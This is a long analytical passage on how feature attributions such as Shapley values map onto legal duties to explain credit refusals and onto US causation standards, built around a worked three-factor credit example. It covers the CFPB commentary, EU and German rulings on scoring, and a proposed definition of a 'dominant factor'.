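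The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. They don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

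For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor, and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either.

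So the principal reasons are the factors that contribute most to the gap between the applicant and a comparison group, and the two averages are in effect two baselines. Neither method tests whether a factor accounts for more than half of the gap, or whether the lender would have approved the loan without that factor.

In a traditional scorecard, a factor's interventional Shapley value, with the group as the reference, equals the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a more complex model can therefore use Shapley values as a natural extension of the accepted methods. But the commentary assumes that each factor has its own score, and factors in a model with interactions don't have separate scores.

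Suppose that 30 percent of applicants have a short history, 10 percent a recent missed payment and 40 percent high balances, and that these problems occur independently of one another. The lender refuses everyone who scores 20 or more. The passing applicants closest to refusal score 16, because they have a short history and a missed payment. Next come those who score 14, with a short history and high balances. Our applicant's Shapley values then depend on the comparison group as follows:

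| Comparison group | A, short history | B, missed payment | C, high balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8.4 | 18.7 | 9.1 |
| Passing applicants who score 14 or 16 | 0 | 24 | 3.7 |
| Passing applicants who score 16 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The short history doesn't appear in the last two rows because everyone who barely passed has one too. The missed payment ranks first in the first two rows and accounts for more than half of the gap, but in the last row it contributes nothing, and the high balances are the only reason left. The last two rows both use applicants who barely passed, and the commentary doesn't specify how close to the minimum they must be. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only eight possible scores and a real model has many more, but a lender with a complex model still has to decide how wide to make the group.

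The phrase "substantially similar" allows more freedom in the choice of method, because the two accepted methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and a third method needs to match only one of them.

### Reasons from the process the lender used

Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". So a lender can't name an input that its model ignores, even if that input is closely correlated with one the model uses. This is a good argument for interventional Shapley values over conditional ones, which can give credit to unused inputs. Deleting the unused inputs from the list wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the inputs that the model did use would still lack the credit given to the unused ones.

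The commentary also distinguishes between lenders that reach the same decisions in different ways. If a lender refuses someone because of a single factor that triggers automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor. Of the two lenders that refuse the same people, the one whose checklist starts with the length of the credit history must tell our applicant about the short history. The lender with a cut-off of 10 could compare our applicant with clean files and put the missed payment first.

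Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the commentary then requires reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer considered factors that the score had already counted. If the score falls in a gray band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. A single set of Shapley values for the whole process would mix the stages, so the lender needs a record of where the application failed.

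### From Shapley values to a refusal letter

Once a lender has chosen a comparison group and calculated the attributions, it can discard the inputs that helped the applicant, sort the rest by the size of their attributions, and convert the top few into phrases for the letter. The best tools in the tests by Blattner and colleagues selected inputs this way.

Converting fields into phrases can change which reason comes first. When our lender recorded the missed payment in two fields, the short history moved into first place, so a letter based on the ranking of fields would start with it. If the lender first adds up the fields that share the phrase "recent missed payment", that phrase gets 20 points and comes first. The commentary doesn't specify whether a "factor" is a field in the database or a phrase in the letter.

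How a lender divides joint effects matters less when the law allows several reasons. A letter to our applicant can list all three inputs, so the missed payment and the high balances both appear however the lender splits their 24 joint points. With hundreds of inputs, though, the splitting rule can determine which ones are listed.

The same tests showed that a letter can meet these requirements and still be a poor guide to getting approved. The commentary doesn't require the listed reasons to be ones whose removal would reverse the decision.

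In two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB stated that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, and that a lender can't just pick the nearest item on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons stayed in force because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, announced two months later, concerned alleged failures to meet this duty.

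### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires that consumers who receive a credit score also receive the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance "based on their effect on the credit score". According to the CFPB commentary, a lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone must disclose up to four of these factors, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them.

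This rule requires a ranking by effect on the score, which is more demanding than requiring "principal reasons". But it doesn't define effect. The short history could come first or last on our applicant's list, depending on whether an input's effect means how much it changes the score of an otherwise clean file or how much the applicant's score would improve without it.

The commentary states that listing the key factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. The factors and the reasons can differ because the input with the largest effect on the credit score might not be the one that led to the refusal. A lender might also refuse someone for a reason that the score doesn't cover, such as a low income.

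### Equal weighting and the EU's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an automated decision about them. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what that phrase requires. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

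Even if it were true, "equal weighting" would have told her little about the reasons for her result. If a model adds 10 points of risk for each of three problems, the weights are equal, but someone with only two of the problems gets 10 points from each and none from the third. A weight in this sense is a property of the model, while a contribution also depends on the applicant and the baseline. In a model with interactions, an input such as our applicant's missed payment has no single weight.

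An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the bureau should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone with all this could rerun the calculation and apply any of the definitions of dominance discussed earlier.

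The CJEU held instead that the bureau must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used and how. The judgment also requires an explanation of why the actual result differed from the one that equal weighting had supposedly produced.

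The CJEU then suggested that the Austrian court might find it a sufficient explanation to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a but-for test. At the cut-off of 20, the lender could tell our applicant that removing either the missed payment or the high balances would have reversed the refusal, but that a longer history would not have.

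The lender can give this explanation without deciding how to divide the 24 joint points, but the explanation doesn't identify a main reason, because nothing ranks one necessary input above the other. At a cut-off of 10, no single change reverses the decision, so the lender would have to describe changes to pairs of inputs. The judgment doesn't specify whether to vary the data one item at a time, how large the changes should be, or whether the "result" is the score or the decision.

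The difference between the expert's list and the CJEU's standard matters when the explanation might be false. A few plain sentences are easier to understand than a formula but much harder to check. The Austrian customer had already received intelligible information that appeared to contradict what the bureau had told the phone company. If a company claims that the relevant information is a trade secret, the CJEU requires it to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which must weigh the competing interests. The authority or court can then check the explanation, though only it may see the details.

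### Main elements and relative importance

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess people's creditworthiness. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't define "main elements", which could mean the inputs that mattered most or the steps of the procedure, including what a human contributed after seeing the system's output. An attribution for the model's score would cover only part of that procedure. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so people refused credit may still rely on the GDPR.

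Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to recommender systems, such as those that order the posts in a social media feed. Platforms must describe the main parameters in their terms and conditions, including the criteria that are "most significant" and the reasons for the parameters' "relative importance". This explanation is global, meaning it is the same for every user, like FICO's published weights. The article doesn't require numerical weights, so a platform could comply by explaining that it ranks watch time above recency because users prefer this. That wouldn't explain why a particular video appeared in someone's feed.

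### Whether the score decided the refusal

Whether a German consumer can demand an explanation from a credit bureau depends first on how dominant the bureau's score is in another company's decision. The bureau calculates the score, but a bank or phone company decides whether to offer a contract, using the score as one input. The CJEU ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. According to a summary by the consumer federation vzbv (2026), calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in whether a business concludes a contract. In the official English version of the ruling, the test is whether the business "draws strongly" on the score.

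The ruling didn't set a percentage or any other measure of how strong a bank's reliance on a score must be. The reliance is obvious if the bank automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, but if it combines the score with income and other debts, an outsider can't tell how much the score mattered.

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) addressed this problem in four judgments about SCHUFA. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the consumer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made an unfavorable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that presumption.

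Timing is weak evidence that the score was decisive, since the bank might have refused the loan because of the applicant's income. The BGH accepted it because consumers can't see how a bank makes its decision, and rights under EU law would have little effect if nobody could prove the facts they depend on. German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, which SCHUFA's side could cite, but the court held that this duty doesn't show how much weight the score has in practice. Six higher regional courts had previously required more proof from consumers.

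Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that consumers get a full explanation only after a score has harmed them, so they can't examine the scoring system in advance. The objection has some force for weights, because a model's weights are the same before and after a refusal. But a particular decision can be explained only after someone has made it using a cut-off.

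### An order that was too vague

The BGH's judgments also concern the explanation itself. In the lead case, a man had received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023 with a table of all the scores it had sent to companies in the previous year. For each score, the table rated several types of data from "++" down to "–". According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the types listed in the judgments include past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, credit use, the length of the credit history and general data such as date of birth. The man's probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent across inquiries from the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why.

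The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the criteria that influenced the score most strongly ("am stärksten"). The BGH set the order aside, partly because the Dresden court had treated it as irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the man. Pfitzer reports that the BGH also held that the words "am stärksten" were too vague.

It would be hard to tell whether SCHUFA had obeyed such an order. If ordered to name the two criteria that most strongly influenced the applicant's score, the lender in our example could include or omit the short history, depending on how it measured influence. The order as Pfitzer describes it didn't even specify how many criteria to name.

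Where a score was decisive, however, the BGH requires SCHUFA to explain the criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores, and can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The claimants may now reword their requests. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court still has to decide how detailed the explanation must be.

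How SCHUFA could express the weights depends on the model. Blasek (2025) reports that SCHUFA used to tell people roughly how the calculation worked, such as by naming logistic regression, but not how much weight each item had. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, each input adds a fixed amount to the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. The weights are clear on that scale, but consumers see percentages. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises one of 98 percent only to 99.3 percent, so an explanation should make clear which scale it uses.

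### Criteria, categories and points

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on November 20, 2026. A 2024 statement to the German parliament (Bundestag) about an earlier draft called for showing consumers the weights of the five most important criteria and how the broader categories compare. It also called for clear definitions of "criteria" and "categories", so that people could trace an explanation back to something they had done and correct any errors.

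Specifying how many criteria to list avoids one problem with "most strongly". Defining the categories deals with another, because the way a company groups its data can determine which item ranks first. But a list of five criteria still needs a rule for measuring importance, and the criteria with the largest weights in the model may not be the ones that lowered a particular person's score.

SCHUFA has since replaced the scoring method at issue in the lawsuits. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, dates the change to March 17, 2026, and says SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. The new score is in points and has twelve published criteria. Hubrig calls the criteria only "supposedly" transparent.

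A points system can make weights much easier to explain if the points for separate criteria add up, as in a traditional scorecard, because there are no joint effects to divide among the criteria. Consumers can then see where they lost points, although which loss is largest may depend on whether they compare their points with the maximum or with a typical person's. To find out why a bank turned them down, they would also need to know the bank's cut-off and what it considered besides the score.

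## Legal tests for whether one factor caused a decision

Someone who learns the reasons for a decision may argue in court that one of them, such as their age or race, was unlawful. The court must then decide whether that factor caused the decision. US law has several standards for this, some much stricter than others, and the statute or type of claim determines which one applies. None of the three inputs in our credit example is legally protected, but they can stand in for the factors a court compares.

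### But-for causes

Jack Gross was 54 when his employer, FBL, gave many of his duties to a colleague in her early forties. He sued for age discrimination. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had played a part in his demotion, unless FBL proved that it would have demoted him anyway. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that instruction in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009). The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids employers to act "because of" age, which the majority took to mean that age must be a but-for cause. The employee has to prove this, and the burden never shifts to the employer.

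In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which held that employers may not fire people for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts apply the but-for test when they "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If a car accident happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each failure is a but-for cause. An employer therefore can't escape liability by pointing to another contributing factor, even a more important one.

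In our example, the missed payment (B) and the high balances (C) are both but-for causes of the refusal when the cut-off is 20, but when the cut-off is 10, the refusal has no but-for cause.

The ranking of the attributions doesn't matter for this test. At a cut-off of 40, the short history (A) is a but-for cause even though it has the lowest attribution, because the applicant would have scored 30 without it.

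The but-for test also applies to some claims about lending. Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, forbids race discrimination in making contracts. According to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, the Supreme Court unanimously held in March 2020, in a case against Comcast, that plaintiffs under this section must show that race was a but-for cause of their injury.

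### Motivating factors and tainted scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, has an easier test. Since 1991, employees have been able to win by showing that one of these traits was "a motivating factor", even though other factors also motivated the employer. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the employee can't get damages or the job back, but the court can still declare that the employer broke the law and award legal fees.

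A natural formal counterpart of the motivating-factor test is that changing the input changes the decision for at least one combination of the other inputs. Only B and C meet this test at the cut-off of 20, but all three inputs meet it at 10. If B were a protected trait, it would be a motivating factor at the cut-off of 10, but the lender could show that the short history alone would have led to the refusal.

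The case of A at the cut-off of 20 is less clear. The short history added 12 points to the score that led to the refusal, so in one sense it contributed, but it could not have changed the decision whatever else was in the file.

The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), about age discrimination by federal employers. According to OCWR (2020), the office that enforces workplace law in Congress, these employers break the law if considerations of age have "tainted" a personnel action. The Court gave the example of an employer that scores two candidates for promotion on legitimate grounds, then deducts five points from anyone over 40. The younger candidate scores 90, and the older one scores 85 before the deduction and 80 after it. The younger candidate would have won anyway, so age wasn't a but-for cause of the promotion, but the employer still treated the older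 candidate worse because of age. This unequal treatment is enough to make the employer liable, but not enough for the older candidate to get damages or reinstatement.

An attribution fits this standard unusually well. With a candidate under 40 as the baseline, age has an attribution of −5, which is the unequal treatment the Court objected to.

### Substantial factors

Courts developed another standard for injuries with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a negligently started fire merges with a second fire and burns down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law, lets a court hold the negligent person liable if their fire was a "substantial factor" in the destruction. Its 2010 successor drops that phrase and uses the but-for test, with an exception for cases where several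 causes, or sets of causes, would each have been enough to cause the injury.

At a cut-off of 10, our applicant's refusal resembles the two fires. The short history was enough alone, and so were the missed payment and the high balances together, so all three inputs count as causes under the exception. At 20, only B and C do. The motivating-factor test gives the same results, because both tests in effect depend on whether an input belongs to some smallest sufficient set. "Substantial" also suggests a minimum size, but courts have no number for it.

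The Supreme Court has been reluctant to extend this approach. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died with several drugs in his body, including heroin from the defendant. The Court required the prosecution to prove that the heroin was a but-for cause of the death, not just a contributing one, at least where the heroin alone would not have killed him.

### Predominant factors in redistricting

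State legislatures draw the boundaries of US congressional districts, and they almost always know the racial makeup of the areas they move. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this knowledge alone doesn't make a map suspect. Challengers must prove that race was the "predominant factor" in placing a significant number of voters inside or outside a district, by showing that the legislature put race ahead of neutral principles, such as keeping districts compact.

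This standard concerns which of two conflicting considerations gives way. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the majority repeated an earlier description of race as the criterion that "could not be compromised". The closest counterpart in our example is an input that leads to a refusal whatever the other inputs are. At a cut-off of 10, the lender refuses anyone with a short history, however good the rest of the file is. At a cut-off of 20, no single input guarantees a refusal.

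More than one criterion can be beyond compromise, although the word "predominant" implies only one. At a cut-off of 4, a short history and a missed payment each lead to a refusal regardless of everything else. Redistricting has the same problem because legislatures cannot compromise on the requirement that districts have equal populations. In a 2015 case about Alabama, the Supreme Court avoided the conflict by treating equal population as a given rather than as a factor to weigh against race.

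*Alexander* also shows how hard it is to prove predominance when two factors are closely correlated. South Carolina's legislature wanted to make a district more Republican, which is lawful as far as federal courts are concerned. At least 90 percent of the state's Black voters had supported the Democratic candidate for president in 2020, so a map drawn for party advantage could look much like one drawn by race. The majority held that challengers lose if either politics or race could explain the boundaries.

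The challengers relied on four expert reports, and the majority rejected all of them. Two did not account for party preference. The other two did, but left out whether districts were compact and contiguous. The majority also faulted the challengers for not providing an alternative map to show that the legislature could achieve its political goal with a better racial balance.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 29, 2026) complicated the predominance test. Louisiana had created a second majority-Black district because it expected a court to impose one otherwise. Race was therefore the reason for the district, but politics helped determine its shape, since the state chose boundaries that protected an influential incumbent. The majority listed the predominance rule among the problems in the existing case law because it made the outcome depend on whether race or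 politics came first. The Court did not try to weigh the two motives against each other. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of review, because the state's "underlying goal was racial", and struck down the map.

The majority still required challengers to separate race from politics. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the new requirements make it nearly impossible to prove that a map unlawfully dilutes minority votes, because race and party are linked almost everywhere such claims arise. On May 11, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) set aside lower-court judgments about Alabama's districts so that the courts could reconsider them in light of *Callais*.

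### Prevailing factors

Missouri's workers' compensation law comes closest to the everyday idea of a main cause. A worker can be compensated for an accident only if it was "the prevailing factor" in causing the worker's medical condition and disability, which the statute defines as "the primary factor, in relation to any other factor". In 2005, the legislature replaced a more lenient substantial-factor test with this wording. If a worker with an already damaged back lifts a heavy box and can no longer work, someone has to decide whether the lifting or the earlier damage was the primary factor.

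A test that compares one factor with every other factor corresponds to asking whether one input has the largest attribution. Only one input can meet this standard, and none does if there is a tie for the largest. In our example, which input has the largest attribution also depends on whether we explain the score or the decision.

Whether a factor meets the standard also depends on how finely we divide the other factors. A worker's accident might outrank age, old injuries and arthritis when each is counted separately, but not when they are grouped as one "pre-existing condition". Florida avoids this by requiring the work accident to be more than 50 percent responsible compared with all other causes combined. Calculating that percentage still requires someone to decide how to divide joint effects.

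Congress could have written "solely" or "primarily because of" into Title VII. The majority in *Bostock* noted that other federal statutes use these phrases, and that Title VII uses neither.

### The standards compared

| Standard | Formal counterpart | Refusal at 20 or more | Refusal at 10 or more | Inputs that can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Removing the input reverses the refusal | B and C | none | any number |
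| Motivating factor; substantial factor | The input belongs to a smallest sufficient set | B and C | A, B and C | one or more |
| Tainted by the factor (*Babb*) | The input worsened the score | A, B and C | A, B and C | any number |
| Predominant factor | The input leads to refusal whatever the others are | none | A | any number |
| Prevailing factor, for the score | Largest Shapley value of the score | B | B | at most one |
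| Prevailing factor, for the decision | Largest Shapley value of the decision | none (tie) | A | at most one |

These counterparts are simplifications, since courts also consider intent, fairness and who has to prove what. But they show the problems with each standard when two separate sets of inputs were each sufficient for refusal, as at the cut-off of 10. Under the but-for test, there is no cause. Under the prevailing-factor test, the missed payment is the prevailing factor in the score, even though the lender would have refused the applicant without it. The short history meets the predominance test, but a challenger who didn't know the lender's formula would probably lose under *Alexander*, because the other two inputs could also explain the refusal. The motivating-factor and substantial-factor tests work best here, but only because they don't require a choice between the causes.

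### What an attribution can show about a protected trait

Suppose an employee's expert finds that age has an interventional Shapley value of 16 points in the model that rejected the employee. If the calculation is exact, the model used age. That supports a claim that age tainted the score, and probably a claim that age was a motivating factor. The value doesn't establish but-for causation, which depends on whether the score would have crossed the cut-off without those 16 points. A conditional Shapley value would be weaker evidence, because it can be positive for a trait the model never uses.

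An attribution of zero for a protected trait doesn't clear the employer either. The model may use the trait in ways that cancel out, or the baseline may hide its effect. If the employer's expert compares a rejected woman only with women who got the job, sex will have an attribution of zero however much the model penalizes women. Testing a discrimination claim requires a baseline in which the trait differs from the applicant's.

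The model may also discriminate through other inputs. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives an example in which loan officers set interest rates using salary and race but ignore zip codes. A developer trains a model on their past decisions and leaves out race, as the law requires. If zip code is correlated with race, the model learns to use zip code as a substitute for race, and the effect of zip code grows in proportion to the correlation. Race has no attribution because it isn't an input, yet the model reproduces part of the officers' discrimination.

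Attributions can help to detect when a model trained without race uses zip code as a substitute for it. Grabowicz and colleagues compare each input's influence in the model trained without race with its influence in a model of the original decisions. Zip code has no influence on the original decisions, so any influence it gains comes from dropping race. Zip code's attribution in the model trained without race wouldn't show this by itself, since a lender could say that zip code reflects local property values. The comparison requires data on race, which a lender may not have.

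*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that looks for patterns across many people. A second model learns to predict each person's protected trait from the Shapley values of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the inputs contribute differently to the first model's decisions for different groups. This can happen even when both groups have the same acceptance rate, because a penalty on one input can offset a bonus on another.

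A positive result on this test is hard to interpret as discrimination, though. If one group has lower incomes on average, the Shapley values for income will help identify its members even if the lender applies the same formula to everyone. A court would still have to decide whether using income was justified. The test also concerns groups, so it can't show why the lender refused a particular person.

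### Attribution as expert evidence

No leading court decision seems to address whether SHAP values can prove that an input caused a decision, though lower courts may have considered the question in little-noticed cases. In a footnote to its 2022 guidance to lenders on credit refusals, since withdrawn, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations of this kind only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to check their accuracy.

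Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), expert testimony in US federal courts must rest on reliable methods and "fit" the question in dispute. An exact Shapley value could pass the reliability test and still fail on fit if the question is but-for causation.

The case for admitting attributions is that courts rarely require a single piece of evidence to prove a claim. Even in redistricting, challengers can use both direct and circumstantial evidence. A model can have hundreds of inputs, and an expert can use attributions to find the few that deserve closer testing. Attributions can also show that a model penalized a trait consistently across thousands of applicants, which would be hard to dismiss as an accident.

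The case against using attributions as legal evidence is that each side can choose the baseline, value function and method that suit it, and a judge or jury may mistake the resulting percentages for shares of causation. Attributions also cover only the model, while the legal question may concern a human who overrode it or the intentions of the people who built it. The rejected reports in *Alexander* suggest that courts will give little weight to a number that leaves out a plausible competing explanation.

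Changing the disputed input and running the model again often gives better evidence than feature attribution. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected older applicants. Its complaint alleged that the company rejected an applicant, then offered her an interview after she reapplied the next day with a later date of birth and otherwise identical information. The case settled for $365,000 in 2023.

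*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving everyone affected by an important automated decision a right to run such tests. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which shows that the year was a but-for cause of the rejection. She would still have to argue that the year stood in for her age and not, say, for how recent her training was.

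Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system's inputs, outputs or logic succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with one case in 11 for those who obtained none. People with such evidence succeeded 94 percent of the time whether the organization had given them a detailed explanation or none. Stewart coded the cases alone and attributes much of the gap to selection, since lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove. The figures therefore don't show that access causes people to succeed, but they give little reason to think that a company's own list of attributions would adequately replace access to its model.

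## What a workable definition of a dominant factor must specify

If the lender tells our applicant that the missed payment was the dominant factor in the refusal, nobody can test that claim until the lender has specified eight things. If any of them is left unspecified, two people can examine the same model and file and correctly name different factors.

| What to specify | How the answer can change if it stays open |
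|---|---|
| The output: score or decision | At a cut-off of 10, the missed payment has the largest attribution for the score, but the short history has the largest for the decision |
| What counts as one factor | Recording the missed payment in two fields moves the short history into first place |
| The comparison case | Compared with someone who has also missed a payment, the applicant's missed payment contributes nothing and the high balances come first |
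| What replaces absent inputs | An input that the model never uses can get half the credit or none |
| The relation required | At a cut-off of 10, the missed payment added most to the score, the short history was sufficient, and nothing was necessary |
| How to credit joint effects | If the missed payment gets less than 46 percent of the joint points, the high balances overtake it |
| The margin over the runner-up | The missed payment leads by 2 points out of 42, which is enough if any lead counts but not if the lead must be 3 points |
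| Who can check, and with what access | If only the lender can run the model, it can settle the other seven after seeing which answer it prefers |

The margin has to allow for error in the calculation, which more computing can reduce. It also has to rule out leads too small to matter, and deciding how small is too small takes judgment. A tenth of the total gap seems a reasonable place to start, though the mathematics doesn't determine that figure.

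Checking depends on records as well as access. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that people can't contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. A lender may retrain its model before an applicant complains, so it would have to keep the applicant's file, the model version it used, the cut-off and the comparison case.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, and it covers about half of this list. Eight of the items are things to report: the output, the grouping of inputs, the baseline, the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, the size of the approximation error, and the known problems that apply. The other two are tests, one of which checks whether scrambling the model's weights changes the attributions, as it should if the attributions reflect what the model learned.

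One of Sarpong and Commey's examples is a credit model with 14 inputs, explained with exact interventional Shapley values and 1,000 reference records. The sample report includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. A lender could disclose all of this without saying whether the largest attribution counts as the main reason, because the checklist doesn't cover what relation or margin a claim of dominance requires. The checklist was never meant to cover this, and Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

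### Two sample definitions

A refusal letter and a lawsuit call for different choices. Here is one possible definition for each:

| | Main reason, for a refusal letter | Dominant cause, for a court |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The score | The decision, at the cut-off the lender used |
| One factor | Everything the letter covers with one phrase | Every field that records the disputed fact |
| Comparison case | An applicant with a clean file | The same applicant with only that factor changed |
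| Absent inputs | Take their values from the clean file | Only the changed factor takes its clean-file value |
| Relation | Adds more to the score than any other factor | Changing it reverses the refusal, and changing any other single factor doesn't |
| Joint effects | The factor must lead under every way of dividing them | No division needed |
| Margin | A tenth of the gap between the two scores | The new score is at least 2 points below the cut-off |
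| Checking | A regulator can repeat the calculation | Experts for both sides can run the model |

Each definition also needs a rule for cases where no factor qualifies. In those cases, the letter names the smallest group of factors that accounts for more than half of the gap under every division, provided only one group of that size does. The court's expert names every factor that would have reversed the refusal on its own. If there are none, the expert lists the smallest sets of factors that would each have done so.

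Our applicant was refused at a cut-off of 20. The splitting ranges showed that neither the short history (A), the missed payment (B) nor the high balances (C) contributes the most under every division of the points, so the refusal has no single main reason. B and C together contribute 30 of the 42 points, and no other pair is guaranteed more than 16. The letter should therefore tell the applicant that no single factor dominates, and that the missed payment and the high balances acted together.

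The definition for courts gives the same answer for a different reason. Changing either B or C reverses the refusal by a margin of at least 4 points, while changing A doesn't reverse it. B and C are therefore both causes, but neither is dominant. Where the law requires only a but-for cause, the second half of the relation doesn't apply, so B and C each qualify.

The two definitions can also give different answers. At a cut-off of 10, the letter would still list B and C, because the score hasn't changed, but the lender would have refused the applicant even without them. The court's expert would report that A alone was enough for a refusal, and so were B and C together. A lender that uses the first definition should therefore also state in the letter whether the refusal would stand without the reasons listed.

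### How often nothing would dominate

These definitions are strict, but both can be met. If the joint effect were worth 5 points instead of 24, the short history would be the main reason, with a lead of at least 3 points in a gap of 23. With the original formula and a cut-off of 16, the missed payment would be the dominant cause. But larger models will often have no dominant factor. Even the best tools that Blattner and colleagues tested rarely found four inputs that together would reverse a complex model's refusal.

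A looser definition would identify a dominant factor in more cases, but not necessarily more reliably. The lender could name the missed payment as our applicant's main reason only if it split the joint points equally and treated a 2-point lead as enough.

When the smallest qualifying group has eight or ten factors, naming them all as "the reason" tells the applicant very little. It would be more honest to rank the factors and state that no small group dominated. Lenders might also be tempted to shrink the group by describing factors more broadly. At the extreme, a single factor called "your credit record" would account for the whole gap every time. The descriptions should be fixed before anyone applies, and be specific enough for applicants to check against their own records.

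### Whether a main reason helps someone contest a decision

A more basic objection is that someone who thinks a refusal was wrong may not need to know which input weighed most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who seek recourse accept the decision and want to know what to change, while people who contest it want evidence that it was mistaken. The paper proves that several common explanations provide only weak evidence of a mistake, even when combined with correct intuitions about how a model should behave. Suppose an explanation shows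 that a lender's model would approve someone almost identical to an applicant it rejected. If such similar people should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the other person rather than rejecting the applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence strong enough to justify a reversal:

- Equally well-supported models disagree about the person.
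- The file contains a wrong value, and correcting it would change the decision.
- Evidence that the model didn't consider would change the conclusion, as when a student accused of cheating produces early drafts.

None of these requires ranking the inputs. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, correcting the file lowers our applicant's score to 14 and removes the grounds for refusal at 20, whether or not the missed payment was the main reason.

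Disagreement between models seems the weakest of the three. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve someone and 70 would refuse, at least 30 are wrong about that person, but they could be the 30 that approve. The figure measures how unreliable the process of choosing a model is for this person, which is a good reason to look again, but it isn't the probability that the refusal was wrong.

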